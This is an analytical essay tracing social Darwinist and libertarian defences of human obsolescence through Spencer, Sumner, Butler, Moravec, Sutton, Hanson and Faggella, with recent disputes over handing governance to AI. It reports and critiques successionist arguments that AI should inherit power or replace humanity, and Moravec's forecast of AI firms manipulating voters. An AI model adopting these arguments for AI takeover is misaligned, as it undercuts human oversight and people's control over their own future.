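# Social Darwinist and libertarian arguments for human obsolescence in the AI debate

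## What human obsolescence means and who is said to justify it

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), human obsolescence is the condition in which work, government or the continuation of civilisation no longer requires people. Some researchers, investors and writers who expect this condition also defend it. They draw on the older ideas that competition rightly selects what survives and that the state should keep out of free exchange. Critics call these defences social Darwinist, libertarian or both.

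Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. Patel agreed with all four steps and with the conclusion, but was still worried. He pointed out that people would hesitate to hand over power to the next generation if they knew it would be Nazis, even though Nazis were human too.

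In *The future of AI*, a lecture abstract, Sutton adds that people should embrace the change "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Successionism, the view that AI should take humanity's place as the ruler or the main inhabitant of the future, begins with this kind of recommendation. Patel shares the forecast but is not a successionist.

The question is pressing in late 2026 because AI systems now do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

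### Work, government and civilisation

People are obsolete as workers when nobody will pay them a living wage for anything they can do. This depends on prices, so a translator may translate as well as ever and still find no buyers because a machine does the job for pennies.

Humans are obsolete in government when they no longer make the decisions that bind them, such as those about laws, budgets, courts and wars, though they might still be rich and busy.

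Humans are obsolete for the continuation of civilisation when the farms, power stations and laboratories would keep running without them. The extreme case is extinction, but people can be unnecessary and still exist, and much of the argument is about whether obsolescence leads to extinction.

In ordinary life, not working, having no political power and being regarded as surplus already occur separately. Pensioners no longer sell their labour, but they still vote. The subjects of an absolute monarch work all their lives and have no say in government. Small children neither work nor govern, but their parents do not regard them as surplus.

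Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of Silicon Valley, distinguishes two views in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). On the "replacement view", posthumans (machines or machine-enhanced beings) should take over and humanity should end. On the "coexistence view", both would live side by side. Torres thinks coexistence would collapse once posthumans ran everything, because they would have little reason to keep people who contributed nothing and used up finite resources that could serve other purposes. This argument assumes that posthumans would keep only what is useful to them. It fails if someone manages to build posthumans that care about people for their own sake, and whether anyone can do that is an open technical problem.

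Torres also points out that "people no longer exist" could mean either that humans died out or that they became posthuman. Many in Silicon Valley hope to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers, and they would not call the result extinction. Sutton's term "augmented humans" also allows for this second reading.

A person can hold different views on AI doing human work and AI governing. In November 2026 the news outlet Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent systems. *Being Against Handoverism*, a newsletter post on the dispute, reprints the full reply from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea", but described his view of AI that does larger and larger tasks from start to finish as "mixed". He complained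 that the article had conflated the two, and on this point he was right.

### A forecast is not an endorsement

Predicting obsolescence means claiming that it will happen, and accepting it means being reconciled to it. Justifying it means giving reasons why it would be good or at least permissible, and urging it means advocating it or working to bring it about. A person can do any of these without the others, though people who accept obsolescence usually also predict it.

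Anthropic's document mostly makes predictions about work. The company expects its staff to stop writing code and only review it once Claude's code is as good as theirs, but it does not argue that they ought to lose this work. It also warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and people still choose which problems to work on. One employee it quotes sounds closer to acceptance, calling the experience "a crazy adventure" after about a year of relying on Claude and roughly five months without writing any code. Amodei offers a limited justification. He wrote that automating whole tasks is in many cases "clearly desirable" because it will save lives, but he would slow or even stop some uses to give workers time to adapt.

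Some firms urge the replacement of human labour in their slogans. Zershaaneh Qureshi, in notes on a podcast episode, names two start-ups, Mechanize and Cluely, as examples of firms with taglines like "We're going to automate and replace all human labour". This is a second-hand report, and it does not attribute that exact wording to either firm.

Opinions about government vary just as widely. Elon Musk, who runs the AI and rocket company SpaceX, has predicted for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", according to an Axios report cited in *Being Against Handoverism*. He has also backed technology to enhance the human brain so that people keep some advantage, which suggests he does not welcome that outcome.

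In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an unnamed builder at a large AI laboratory who expects an AI to rule everyone and hopes it will be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome", he told her, but he could see no other course once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. He predicts and accepts this outcome but does not endorse it. Sutton does endorse it, and Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast on what should come after humanity, goes further by wanting people to define and create a "worthy successor". His *A Blissful Successor Beyond Darwinian Life* presents the podcast as a search for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future".

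A person can expect superintelligence and still oppose letting it rule society. In late 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that superintelligence was arriving and, in the same post, rejected a "handover" of society to it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Musk's position on the continuation of civilisation is the hardest to place, because he has used the same metaphor first with worry and later with approval. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system. In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Musk hoped on Twitter that humans were "not just the biological boot loader". In early October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*,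 reproduces the post and the reaction of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life on Earth* (2026) interprets it similarly. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk had recast an old warning and kept his concerns about safety.

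On 1 December, Musk told a podcast that he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both develop, according to *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), from the Romanian outlet Gândul. The October post treats a civilisation that has outgrown its makers as a success, but that doesn't mean he wants the makers gone, and the December remark is evidence against that reading.

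Faggella's interview with Martin Rees, the astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, which Faggella takes to sum up Rees's position. The title gives no reason to step aside if the machines have no experiences. "Step aside" could mean that humans should give up government or that they should give up existence.

| | Work | Government | Continuation of civilisation |
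|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Anthropic, on writing code | Musk, on "pet Labradors" | Musk in 2014, as a fear |
| Accepting | An Anthropic employee who stopped writing code | The AI builder whom Teslo met | Rees, if the machines are conscious |
| Justifying | Amodei, for some tasks | Sutton | Musk in October 2026, as his critics read him |
| Urging | Start-up slogans about replacing all labour | Faggella | The successionists of Vox's definition |

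The bottom right-hand cell contains a definition, while the others name people. In a Vox article quoted by Torres, Sigal Samuel defined AI successionists as those who think that humanity should usher in AI as its rightful heir, "Even if that means we go extinct." Handoverism, the view that aligned AI should hold positions of control because this would serve human interests, belongs in the government column, not in any column to its right.

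### Selection and rights

Two kinds of reason do most of the work in the justifying row, and both need definitions.

Natural selection happens wherever the members of a population vary, their offspring inherit some of that variation, and the variants reproduce at different rates because of how they differ. If they all reproduced at the same rate, the mix of traits would change only by chance. When all three conditions hold, the mix shifts over generations without anyone having to intend it.

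Fitness is the rate at which a type leaves copies or descendants. Suppose a type makes up a share *p* of a population and leaves *w* copies per member in each generation, while everything else leaves *v*. Its share in the next generation is *pw* / (*pw* + (1 − *p*)*v*). If the type starts at 1% and leaves 10% more copies than its rivals, it becomes the majority in the 49th generation. The result is the same whether the type is a kinder ape or a more harmful virus, so fitness in this sense does not measure worth.

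Social Darwinism is the use of natural selection to justify social outcomes. Applied to AI, the argument runs like this: types that compete better displace the rest; AI will compete better than people; what wins such a competition is better, or deserves its place; therefore AI should displace people. Drop the third step and only a forecast remains. (Sutton's version is not even strictly about natural selection. He told Patel that future AIs may come from design and may not replicate at all, so his claim rests on a looser idea of competition for resources and power.)

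Libertarianism is the view that people own themselves and their property, and that force is justified only to protect those rights. Many libertarians conclude that the only legitimate state is a minimal one that protects persons, property and contracts. Such a state would run police, courts and an army, but would not pay pensions or license AI models.

These premises support an argument about obsolescence that does not depend on fitness. A company that builds an AI with its own money and sells it to willing buyers takes nothing that belongs to anyone else. The workers who lose their customers had no right to those customers. So nobody may forcibly stop the sale, even if wages fall to nothing. The argument is weakest in its claim that the company takes nothing from anyone. An AI that might kill bystanders exposes them to a risk they never agreed to, and a libertarian who takes that risk seriously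 can call for force against the builder on the same principles.

The selection argument and the rights argument are logically independent. The first concerns which outcome is good, and the second concerns what people may do to each other in bringing an outcome about. A general who believes that the strongest intelligence ought to prevail could have his government violate property rights by seizing the chip factories to build it. A libertarian could think a world without human work would be miserable and still deny that anyone may ban the machines. Refuting one argument therefore doesn't refute the other. Property rights could still rule out a ban even if winning proves nothing about worth, and the winner could still deserve to win even if a democratic majority may override property rights.

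Some people combine the Social Darwinist and libertarian arguments. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began in 2022 and wants AI and markets to develop as fast as possible without central control, draws on both. Sutton also does to a point. He opposes centralised control of AI, and he told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with the argument from inevitability, because if consent is required, the succession is wrong when the public refuses it, even if it is inevitable.

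### Who uses which word

"Social Darwinist" is nearly always a label that critics apply to others, and historians dispute whether it fits even Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who most often gets it. "Libertarian" is often a self-description, and when someone calls himself a libertarian, that is strong evidence that the label fits. A critic who calls someone a social Darwinist is claiming that the person infers that winners deserve to win from the fact that they win, and the critic has to find that inference in what the person wrote or said.

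"Obsolete" can also be an accusation. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a newsletter article from November 2026, calls the race to build human-level AI "the Obsoleting Project" and describes Amodei's aim as replacing people with machines. Its underlying complaint is that people never consented to this, because a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology at all, and nobody held that vote. This is a serious objection to how Anthropic operates, but it does not show that Amodei wants people to stop governing.

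Torres goes further and counts Amodei among the "pro-extinctionists", while granting that Amodei would probably never say in public that the biological species should die out. The label rests on Torres's prediction that posthumans, once they exist, would not keep humans around for long. The prediction is a fair challenge to Amodei, because he has defended research that might lead to posthumans. But the label groups him with people who welcome human extinction, which he has never endorsed.

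## Spencer, Sumner and Butler: the nineteenth-century sources

Herbert Spencer (1820–1903) was an English philosopher who wanted to explain biology, psychology, society and morals with one theory of evolution. In his first book, *Social Statics* (1851), he argued that the state has no right to tax people for public relief of the poor, and that such relief keeps society from shedding its weaker members. The two arguments appear a few pages apart in the same chapter, and people still disagree about which one he relied on.

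### The argument from rights

Spencer began with the law of equal freedom, his principle that everyone may use their faculties as they please, provided they leave everyone else the same liberty. He derived rights to life, property, speech and free exchange from it. He held that government exists to protect these rights, and that when it taxes people for anything else, it takes property it is supposed to guard. He opened the chapter on poor laws in *Social Statics* by writing that securing a man's right to pursue what he wants is "quite a separate thing from insuring him satisfaction".

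Spencer applied the principle even to local taxes for drains, paving and street lamps, which he considered illegitimate. He admitted that this "seems an awkward conclusion" but accepted it, and suggested that private companies could drain houses and disconnect anyone who didn't pay. He also had a good argument for religious dissenters, who objected to paying for a state church. He argued that if nobody may make a man fund a creed he rejects, a parish may not make him fund its choice of paupers. Neither his argument against local taxes nor his argument against parish relief depends on who is fit.

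The same principle led the young Spencer to attack private property in land, as the libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski recounts in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Bleeding Heart History of Libertarian Thought*. Spencer argued that if individuals may own part of the earth, they may own all of it. Everyone else would then live there "by sufferance only", and the owners could lawfully expel them. He wanted the state to be the sole landlord, and in the poor-law chapter he called parish relief "hush-money" for people whom unjust land tenure had robbed. He had abandoned the plan by the time he wrote *The Principles of Ethics*, but the difficulty remains for anyone who owns nothing and can't sell their work.

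### The argument from selection

Spencer then argued that predators benefit herds of grazing animals by killing the old, the sick and the slow, which spares them a lingering death and keeps the herd adapted to its surroundings. He thought the same "stern discipline" operated on people, and that the hunger of the idle and the poverty of the incapable were "the decrees of a large, far-seeing benevolence". He granted that this seems hard on the craftsman who cannot learn his trade, the labourer too ill to compete, and widows and orphans, but concluded that their suffering benefits humanity as a whole. Well-meaning people who interfere, he wrote, forget that society "is constantly excreting its unhealthy, imbecile, slow, vacillating, faithless members". He argued that relief lets the reckless have more children, while its cost leads the provident to have fewer.

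Spencer believed that hardship, besides weeding people out, trains the survivors to work steadily and to give up a small pleasure now for a larger one later. He thought parents pass such acquired habits on to their children, a view that biologists associate with the French naturalist Lamarck. He ranked this training above the weeding out, calling the damage that poor relief does to it "still more injurious."

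Spencer also thought compulsory charity weakened sympathy, which he believed civilisation depended on most. He argued that a man who had paid his poor rate would send a beggar to the parish with an easy conscience. This is hard to reconcile with his praise of weeding out, because people can only exercise sympathy by helping someone, and those who need help are often those whom the "stern discipline" would remove. Spencer saw the difficulty and said he was arguing only against careless almsgiving. He approved of helping people ruined by accidents, fraud or unavoidable ignorance, and he would give even the spendthrift another chance after severe hardship. Such help might slow adaptation a little, but he expected the gain in sympathy usually to outweigh the loss.

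In the same chapter, Spencer also made an argument that doesn't depend on rights or selection. He claimed that relief cannot reduce total distress, because there is only so much food at any time and the upper and middle classes eat about the same amount regardless, so whatever one pauper gains, some other poor person must lose. The argument holds only if those classes never cut back and the food supply cannot grow in response, and he gave little reason to believe either.

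Spencer was harshest in a later chapter, on public health, where he wrote that if people are not "sufficiently complete to live", "they die, and it is best they should die". Critics rarely quote the next paragraph, in which he said it was proper for spontaneous sympathy to soften the process.

Spencer wrote all this eight years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. According to Freedom Circle's *Herbert Spencer*, he coined "survival of the fittest" only after reading Darwin, in *Principles of Biology* (1864). He later insisted that the phrase implied no praise, writing that "Survival of the fittest is not always the survival of the best". The libertarian essay *Will the Real Herbert Spencer Please Stand Up?* quotes this line in his defence and adds that if a society executed redheads, people with other hair would be the fittest there, but we wouldn't have to think them better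 people.

That reading of the phrase is sound, but it does not justify the 1851 passages, where Spencer said not only that the deaths happened but that they were for the best. That conclusion needed a further premise, which he supplied: creatures fully adapted to their conditions are the happiest, so weeding out the badly adapted raises happiness in the long run. This argument is better than simply confusing survival with goodness, as T. H. Huxley and G. E. Moore accused him of doing. But the premise is still a large factual claim, and Spencer offered herds of animals as the evidence for it.

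### The later Spencer, and Sumner

Spencer's later political writing is mainly about coercion. In the preface to *The Man versus the State* (1884), he warned that a gain of freedom in form would bring a loss of freedom in fact unless people took precautions, because elected parliaments kept adding regulations. *The Sins of Legislators*, which Econlib reprints, traces government to aggression. Yet in the same essay Spencer complained of people too soft-hearted to let "the struggle for existence bring on the unworthy the sufferings" that their incapacity or misconduct had earned. He was applying a moral word, "unworthy", to the losers of a struggle that he elsewhere said had nothing to do with better and worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* attributes the book's nastiness to its anti-socialist polemic and finds nothing to match it in his other writings, apart from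 scattered passages.

Spencer's views on the poor also had a source outside biology. In his essay *The Coming Slavery*, he described his uncle Thomas Spencer, a clergyman near Bath who always took the pauper's side until the Poor Law debates of the 1830s changed his mind. *Barack Obama, Social Darwinism, and Survival of the Fittest, Part 3* reports that the uncle cut the parish's poor rates from £700 to £200 a year by teaching skills and thrift, and says Spencer's 1851 chapter on the poor laws essentially elaborated the uncle's opinions.

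Near the end of his career, Spencer devoted ten chapters of *The Principles of Ethics, vol. 2* to what he called positive beneficence, meaning help that people morally owe one another but may not be forced to give. He defined it broadly enough to include campaigning against the lavish funerals that left poor widows with nothing, and taking part in politics, which he considered a duty. He thought honest and efficient courts would do more for human happiness than most philanthropy, since poor litigants were ruining themselves in lawsuits against rich ones.

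William Graham Sumner, a sociologist at Yale, combined the arguments in much the same way. In *What Social Classes Owe to Each Other* (1883), he answered that they owe one another respect and equal liberty, and very little that the law should enforce. He held that rights concern the chances people have, never the results they get. His hero is the "Forgotten Man", who works and pays while two reformers decide what he must do for somebody else. This objection to compulsion doesn't depend on biology. But Sumner also made the selection argument when he wrote that the drunkard in the gutter is where he ought to be, because nature is disposing of him.

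### Hofstadter's label and its critics

Neither Spencer nor Sumner called himself a social Darwinist, and hardly anyone else called them that while they lived. The label became common after 1944, when the historian Richard Hofstadter published *Social Darwinism in American Thought* and described Spencer's doctrine as a "biological apology for laissez-faire".

Leonard (2009), in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism*, supports this with counts from JSTOR, a database of academic journals.

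| Period | Uses of "social Darwinism" and related forms |
|---|---|
| Before 1916 | 11 |
| 1916 to 1943 | 49 |
| 1944 to May 2007 | 4,258 |

The growth of academic publishing after the war must account for some of the last figure, but the first two periods are comparable, with a little over 200,000 articles and reviews in each. Writers applied the term to Spencer only twice before Hofstadter's book, and Hofstadter was the first to apply it to Sumner, in 1941. The few earlier users mostly had militarism and rivalry between nations or races in mind.

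Leonard concedes that a late label can still be accurate, so he relies on other historians for the stronger claim that Darwinian defences of the free market were rare in the period. American businessmen who opposed reform usually appealed to religion, the common good or stories of self-made men. The progressive reformers whom Hofstadter admired used biology freely, and many supported eugenics, the planned control of human heredity. Hofstadter knew this and called it "Darwinian collectivism", but the term did not catch on. The belief that society should improve its stock was therefore never confined to advocates of a small state.

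Zwolinski (2015), in *Social Darwinism and Social Justice*, goes further and calls Spencer's theory of justice "a principled libertarian one". His essay for Bleeding Heart Libertarians gives three reasons for rejecting the Social Darwinist label. Spencer followed Lamarck more than Darwin, he opposed slavery and imperial conquest, and he approved of charity when it was voluntary and did more good than harm. Zwolinski calls the first point a nitpick, and it is one, because predators that kill the slowest animals are selecting among them whichever theory of inheritance is true. The other two points are strong, and they refute the popular view that Spencer wanted the strong to prey on the weak and the poor to go without help.

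The label "libertarian" also fits Spencer imperfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes him as a liberal utilitarian, who defended strict rights because he thought they produced the most happiness in the long run. He also gave up positions that later libertarians value, including the citizen's right to "ignore the state" by refusing its taxes and protection.

Spencer's defenders can also quote him defending the poor. Liberty Matters' *Spencer's Defense of the Poor* (2014) reprints his attack on the "respectable citizen" who sits with his feet on the fender and lectures the poor on their vices. Spencer asked how long such a man's prudence would last on a labourer's food and wages. In a companion piece, *Spencer on Poverty* (2014), a sympathetic scholar admits that Spencer's bad reputation is "partly Spencer's fault" and points to his chapters on poor laws and public health.

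The admission is right. The revisionist reading establishes that Spencer could oppose the poor law on rights alone and that he wanted private people to help. But a right not to pay for someone's food is no reason to call their death the best outcome. Only the selection argument supplies such a reason, and Spencer used it to justify hunger and early death, which makes it social Darwinism in substance even though it came before Darwin's book. His defenders can't dismiss it as a young man's excess, because his abridged *Social Statics* (1902), a late printing of his own revision, keeps both chapters.

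### Butler's machines

Spencer's theory concerned competition among human beings. Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, applied evolution to machines and asked where their development would leave people. Others had come close to applying it this way. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that in 1860 the botanist Asa Gray compared the origin of species to the way one primitive boat gave rise to skiffs and sloops. Gray used the comparison only to illustrate Darwin's theory.

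Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863, under the pen name Cellarius. The letter treats machines as a line of descent that runs from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. Butler describes thirteenth-century clocks as the ancestors of the watch, which might one day drive clocks to extinction. He also finds vestigial organs in machines, such as the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once a broad foot that kept the heat off the table. He wrote that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. In his account, people breed machines as a farmer breeds sheep, by keeping the kinds that serve them.

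Butler thought that this breeding would produce "our own successors". He argued that each improvement gives machines more power to run and regulate themselves, and that this power will be to them what intellect has been to humans. He expected them to surpass people in strength and also in self-control, since they would feel no greed, envy or guilt. Later writers who welcome succession need his claim that the successors will be morally better than people, as well as the claim that they will be stronger.

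Butler expected machines to take over the government of the world and people to become to them what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people would still have work and be treated well, and would probably be better off than before, because machines would depend on them for fuel, repairs and reproduction. But he also noted that machines were already helping to make machines, and that people had every interest in taking this further. Once machines could reproduce alone, his reason for expecting good treatment would no longer hold, and he offered no other. His model of good treatment was also livestock farming, which he defended by claiming that meat-eating has made animals happier on the whole.

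Butler wrote that no "truly philosophic mind" could doubt the eventual supremacy of the machines. He then called for "war to the death" against them, urging people to destroy every machine and return to the primitive condition of the race. He argued that if this was impossible, human servitude to machines had already begun.

Butler's letter, the first sustained argument that machines will succeed humanity, thus called on people to resist them. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who took up the idea more than a century later, welcomed mechanical successors, and Sutton asks people to meet a similar forecast with courage and pride. It is uncertain how seriously Butler meant his letter, because much of it is comic and scholars still dispute whether he was supporting Darwin or criticising him. But both the prophecy and the call to resist are comic, so a reader who takes the prophecy as serious foresight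 cannot dismiss the call to resist just because it is comic.

Two years later, after returning to England, Butler argued against his earlier view in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), a piece he sent to *The Press* (reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces*, 1914). He now thought it a mistake to regard machines as creatures and to expect their "final triumph over mankind", because he saw them as extra limbs. An ape that picked up a stick had lengthened its arm, an umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own together. On this view, better machines make people more capable, and there is no rival species to fear or fight.

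The piece also argues that if tools are limbs, the rich have far more limbs than the poor. Butler concluded that rich and poor are now the main varieties of the human race. In his example, a rich man can sail to England whenever he likes, and a poor man cannot. Butler called the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. Unlike Spencer in his harsher pages, he cautioned that he was not calling the "thousand-horse man" better than the one-horse man, only "more highly organised".

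Butler returned to the darker view in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, markets drive the process in the novel, because people profit from making machines that breed better machines, even though their own bodies may waste away. George Eliot, a close friend of Spencer, added unemployment to the argument in 1879. Her narrator imagines machines that first put less skilled people out of work, then make even the cleverest superfluous, leaving a planet where nothing is conscious. Butler thought she had copied the idea from him.

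## The view that AI is humanity's rightful heir

*Mind Children* (1988), by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, presents intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, whereas Butler had described machines as a rival species. Most later defences of succession start from the same idea as Moravec's, that if the machines descend from people, their taking over is an inheritance and not a defeat.

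### Moravec's mind children

Moravec saw human beings as carrying two inheritances, one genetic and the other a store of learned information in nervous systems, libraries and computers. The second has grown much faster, especially since the invention of printing. It still needs people to look after it, but less so every year. He argued that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture will pass "from generation to generation of ever more capable intelligent machinery", and human DNA "will find itself out of a job".

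Moravec had a reason to welcome the replacement of humans by machines. A person's genes usually survive, reshuffled in children and relatives, but much of what the person learned is lost at death. Anyone who identifies more with their ideas and skills than with their genes therefore already loses most of what they care about when they die. A piano teacher can think of an unrelated pupil as an heir, and a machine that learned from the whole of human culture would be an heir in the same way. Moravec could therefore describe a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny" and insist that this was not oblivion.

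The argument shows that culture could outlive humanity, but not that any person would. A robot that can play all of Bach remembers nothing of the teacher's life. Moravec's answer was a second technology that would replace a person's body and brain with artificial parts, piece by piece, while preserving the person. People who never used it would have heirs only in the looser sense that their culture survived.

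Moravec also estimated when machines would match the human brain. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and concluded that matching it takes about a billion calculations a second, the power of an average supercomputer at the time. He estimated that matching the whole brain would take ten thousand such supercomputers. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) put the same figure at a million personal computers. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate a personal computer would match the brain in about 2034, after forty years of growth. He expected four generations of general-purpose robots, with the competence of reptiles from 2000, mammals from 2010, primates from 2020 and humans from 2030. Household robots have developed more slowly than he expected. Software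 that reasons has advanced much further than machines that can tidy a kitchen, an imbalance Moravec had noticed in the robotics of his day.

### A pension for the whole human race

Moravec thought cheap robots would make people obsolete as workers, and he worried about how they would eat. He imagined robots running the farms and factories while nearly all humans earned a living by amusing one another. Service workers today get their money from customers who work in those primary industries, but robots don't buy services. Money would pile up with the owners of the farms and factories. In what he called the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

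Shareholders would escape this because a company can replace its workers but not its owners. Moravec compared the result to feudalism, with robots as the serfs and capital as the land, and doubted that a voting majority would tolerate it. He mentioned a proposal by James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own the automated industries. Moravec's own plan for "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race" was to tax the robot companies, pay the money out through Social Security, the American state pension, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth.

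This is a long way from a minimal state, and Spencer, who objected to a parish rate for street lamps, would have opposed it. Taxes would be the companies' largest expense. Voters would also write corporate law into the companies' software, break up firms that grew too large and oblige the others to suppress outlaws, by force if necessary. When Blair asked about the plan in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec called redistribution the only answer, "Despite my free-market reflexes". He saw no point in giving people strong incentives to work harder when their best work could not match a machine's.

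So people would stop working but continue to govern. The robots would have no vote, and Moravec had few qualms about holding superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. This seems inconsistent with his view of robots as humanity's children. The arrangement may also fail because he expected the companies to compete for customers by developing detailed models of human psychology, until they could manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Voters whom the companies can manipulate this way do not control the companies' taxes. Competition would also limit the pension, since companies would leave any community that taxed them heavily.

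The arrangement would cover only Earth. Humans who wanted to enhance themselves beyond set bounds would give up their legal standing as humans, take a severance payment and emigrate to space. There they would join the runaway branches of failed companies, and Moravec called both groups "Exes". Human law would have little force among them. An Ex that fell behind its neighbours was "likely to be eaten", and others would use its matter and useful thoughts for their own purposes. Moravec expected a good deal of decency among Exes, because beings that live for ever and forget nothing will avoid cheats. But their principles would also vary and spread at different rates, and he wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter".

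The pensioners on Earth would then live beside the winners of that contest, and robot companies bound by human law would defend the planet. An extract from Moravec's next book, which Blair prints after the interview, suggests how Moravec thought this might end. A bubble of pure computation expands at nearly the speed of light and absorbs entire alien biospheres. It goes on running them as simulations, which he thought would keep them safer, and their inhabitants never notice.

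### Sutton's forecast and his praise

In September 2025, Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument for succession. It starts from the lack of any unified human authority and ends with power passing to the most intelligent. The first step matters because people who disagree about how the world should be run are in no position to stop the succession. The conclusion would also be true if enhanced people, rather than AIs, ran the world forever. A later section covers whether the four steps hold.

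None of them is a claim that succession is good. Sutton told Patel that the possibilities include bad outcomes, but he gave separate reasons for thinking positively about it. He argued that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that building one would be the high point of that effort. He also asked his listeners to take "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now produces designed things that can design others. He described plants, animals and people as replicators. Parents can produce an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works, whereas a designer who understands a mind can change it, and much faster than evolution could.

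The difference between design and replication is real, but it poorly describes the AI that companies now sell. Engineers produce large models by training them, and only partly understand how they work inside. Patel raised a related worry about how quickly "entities we don't fully understand" would acquire power. If design is superior to replication because designers understand what they make, then a mind its makers don't understand belongs with the products of replication.

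Sutton's other reason was that people have less to lose than they think. He argued that most of humanity has no say over nuclear weapons or what states do, and he was open to change because he considered the present state of the world "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian fed up with the tsar in the 1900s would still have wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it.

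Sutton prefers decentralised cooperation to central control because, he said in the interview, people disagree about what the distant future should look like and will come into conflict if each insists on their own version. He would rather they focused on their own goals and families, and he warned against the "entitlement" of thinking that things should always go well for humans because they were here first. Patel compared AI to children, saying that sensible parents don't plan for a son to become president but do try to give him good values. Sutton asked whether any values are universal, then suggested that change should at least be voluntary.

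He has sounded less accommodating elsewhere. *Can Humanity Survive AI*, a magazine article consulted here through a reader's extracts, quotes a 2015 talk in which he imagined that everything fails and AI kills everyone, and asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". It also quotes him saying that "we should not resist succession", although people may resist a change that is voluntary.

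### Hanson on the word "descendant"

Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the question is one of fact. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a July 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that AIs are literally humanity's descendants.

Hanson starts from the general theory of selection, which applies to anything that tends to cause similar future things with the same tendency. DNA does this, and so does culture. Hanson holds that cultural selection has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. A stranger who picks up someone's habits is that person's cultural descendant, even if they share no DNA. AIs now inherit as much human culture as they can absorb, so he counts them as descendants too. He adds that evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals who live alongside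 them, even similar ones, and reliably indulge their descendants, even different ones. He concludes that people who treat future AIs as an invading tribe are mistaking descendants for rivals.

Hanson accepts the strange consequences. If you kick a pebble and it knocks a second pebble the same way, the second pebble's motion is technically your descendant. So is a computer virus you write, or a novel you write that leads other people to write similar ones. Most such lineages are worth little because they soon die out or carry few of their maker's features. He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more features, most need support, do the least harm to other descendants and are likely to spread in many different circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will score well on these criteria.

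One reader commented beneath the post that they doubted many evolutionary biologists would accept such a broad use of the word. Another wrote that people rarely care about descendants as such, but are attached to particular human beings, and to humanity in general because its members share things like the capacity for human experience. A further comment granted that instinct and tradition have taught people to care about biological descendants, but saw no reason to extend that concern to AI just because the word "descendants" can cover both.

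Hanson could be right that AIs would count as our descendants and still be wrong about how much we should care about them. Suppose a grandmother once published a chess opening, and a man she has never met builds his whole game on it. By Hanson's definition, he is her cultural descendant. She will still leave her house to her granddaughter, and she isn't making a mistake about evolution, because the theory explains which tendencies spread, not whom she should love.

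Hanson's own criteria also limit what his argument can support. Human children are descendants through both DNA and culture, and an AI that starved or displaced them would do badly on his criterion of not harming other descendants. At most, he has given a reason to be generous to AIs that live alongside people, and justifying AIs that replace them would take much more.

### Faggella's worthy successor

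Daniel Faggella, the podcaster who wants people to define and create a "worthy successor", asks for more than a family connection. He describes such a successor as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and his definition depends on the claim that these traits give it more moral value.

Faggella calls what gives a being this value *potentia*, Latin for "power". He takes the term from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who distinguished a thing's own power to exist and act (*potentia*) from authority over others (*potestas*). Faggella uses it to mean all the physical and mental powers by which living things keep themselves going, including powers that no creature has yet developed. Evolution has expanded the range of these powers from the first cells to human language and science, and he sees no reason to think this expansion should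 stop at *Homo sapiens*.

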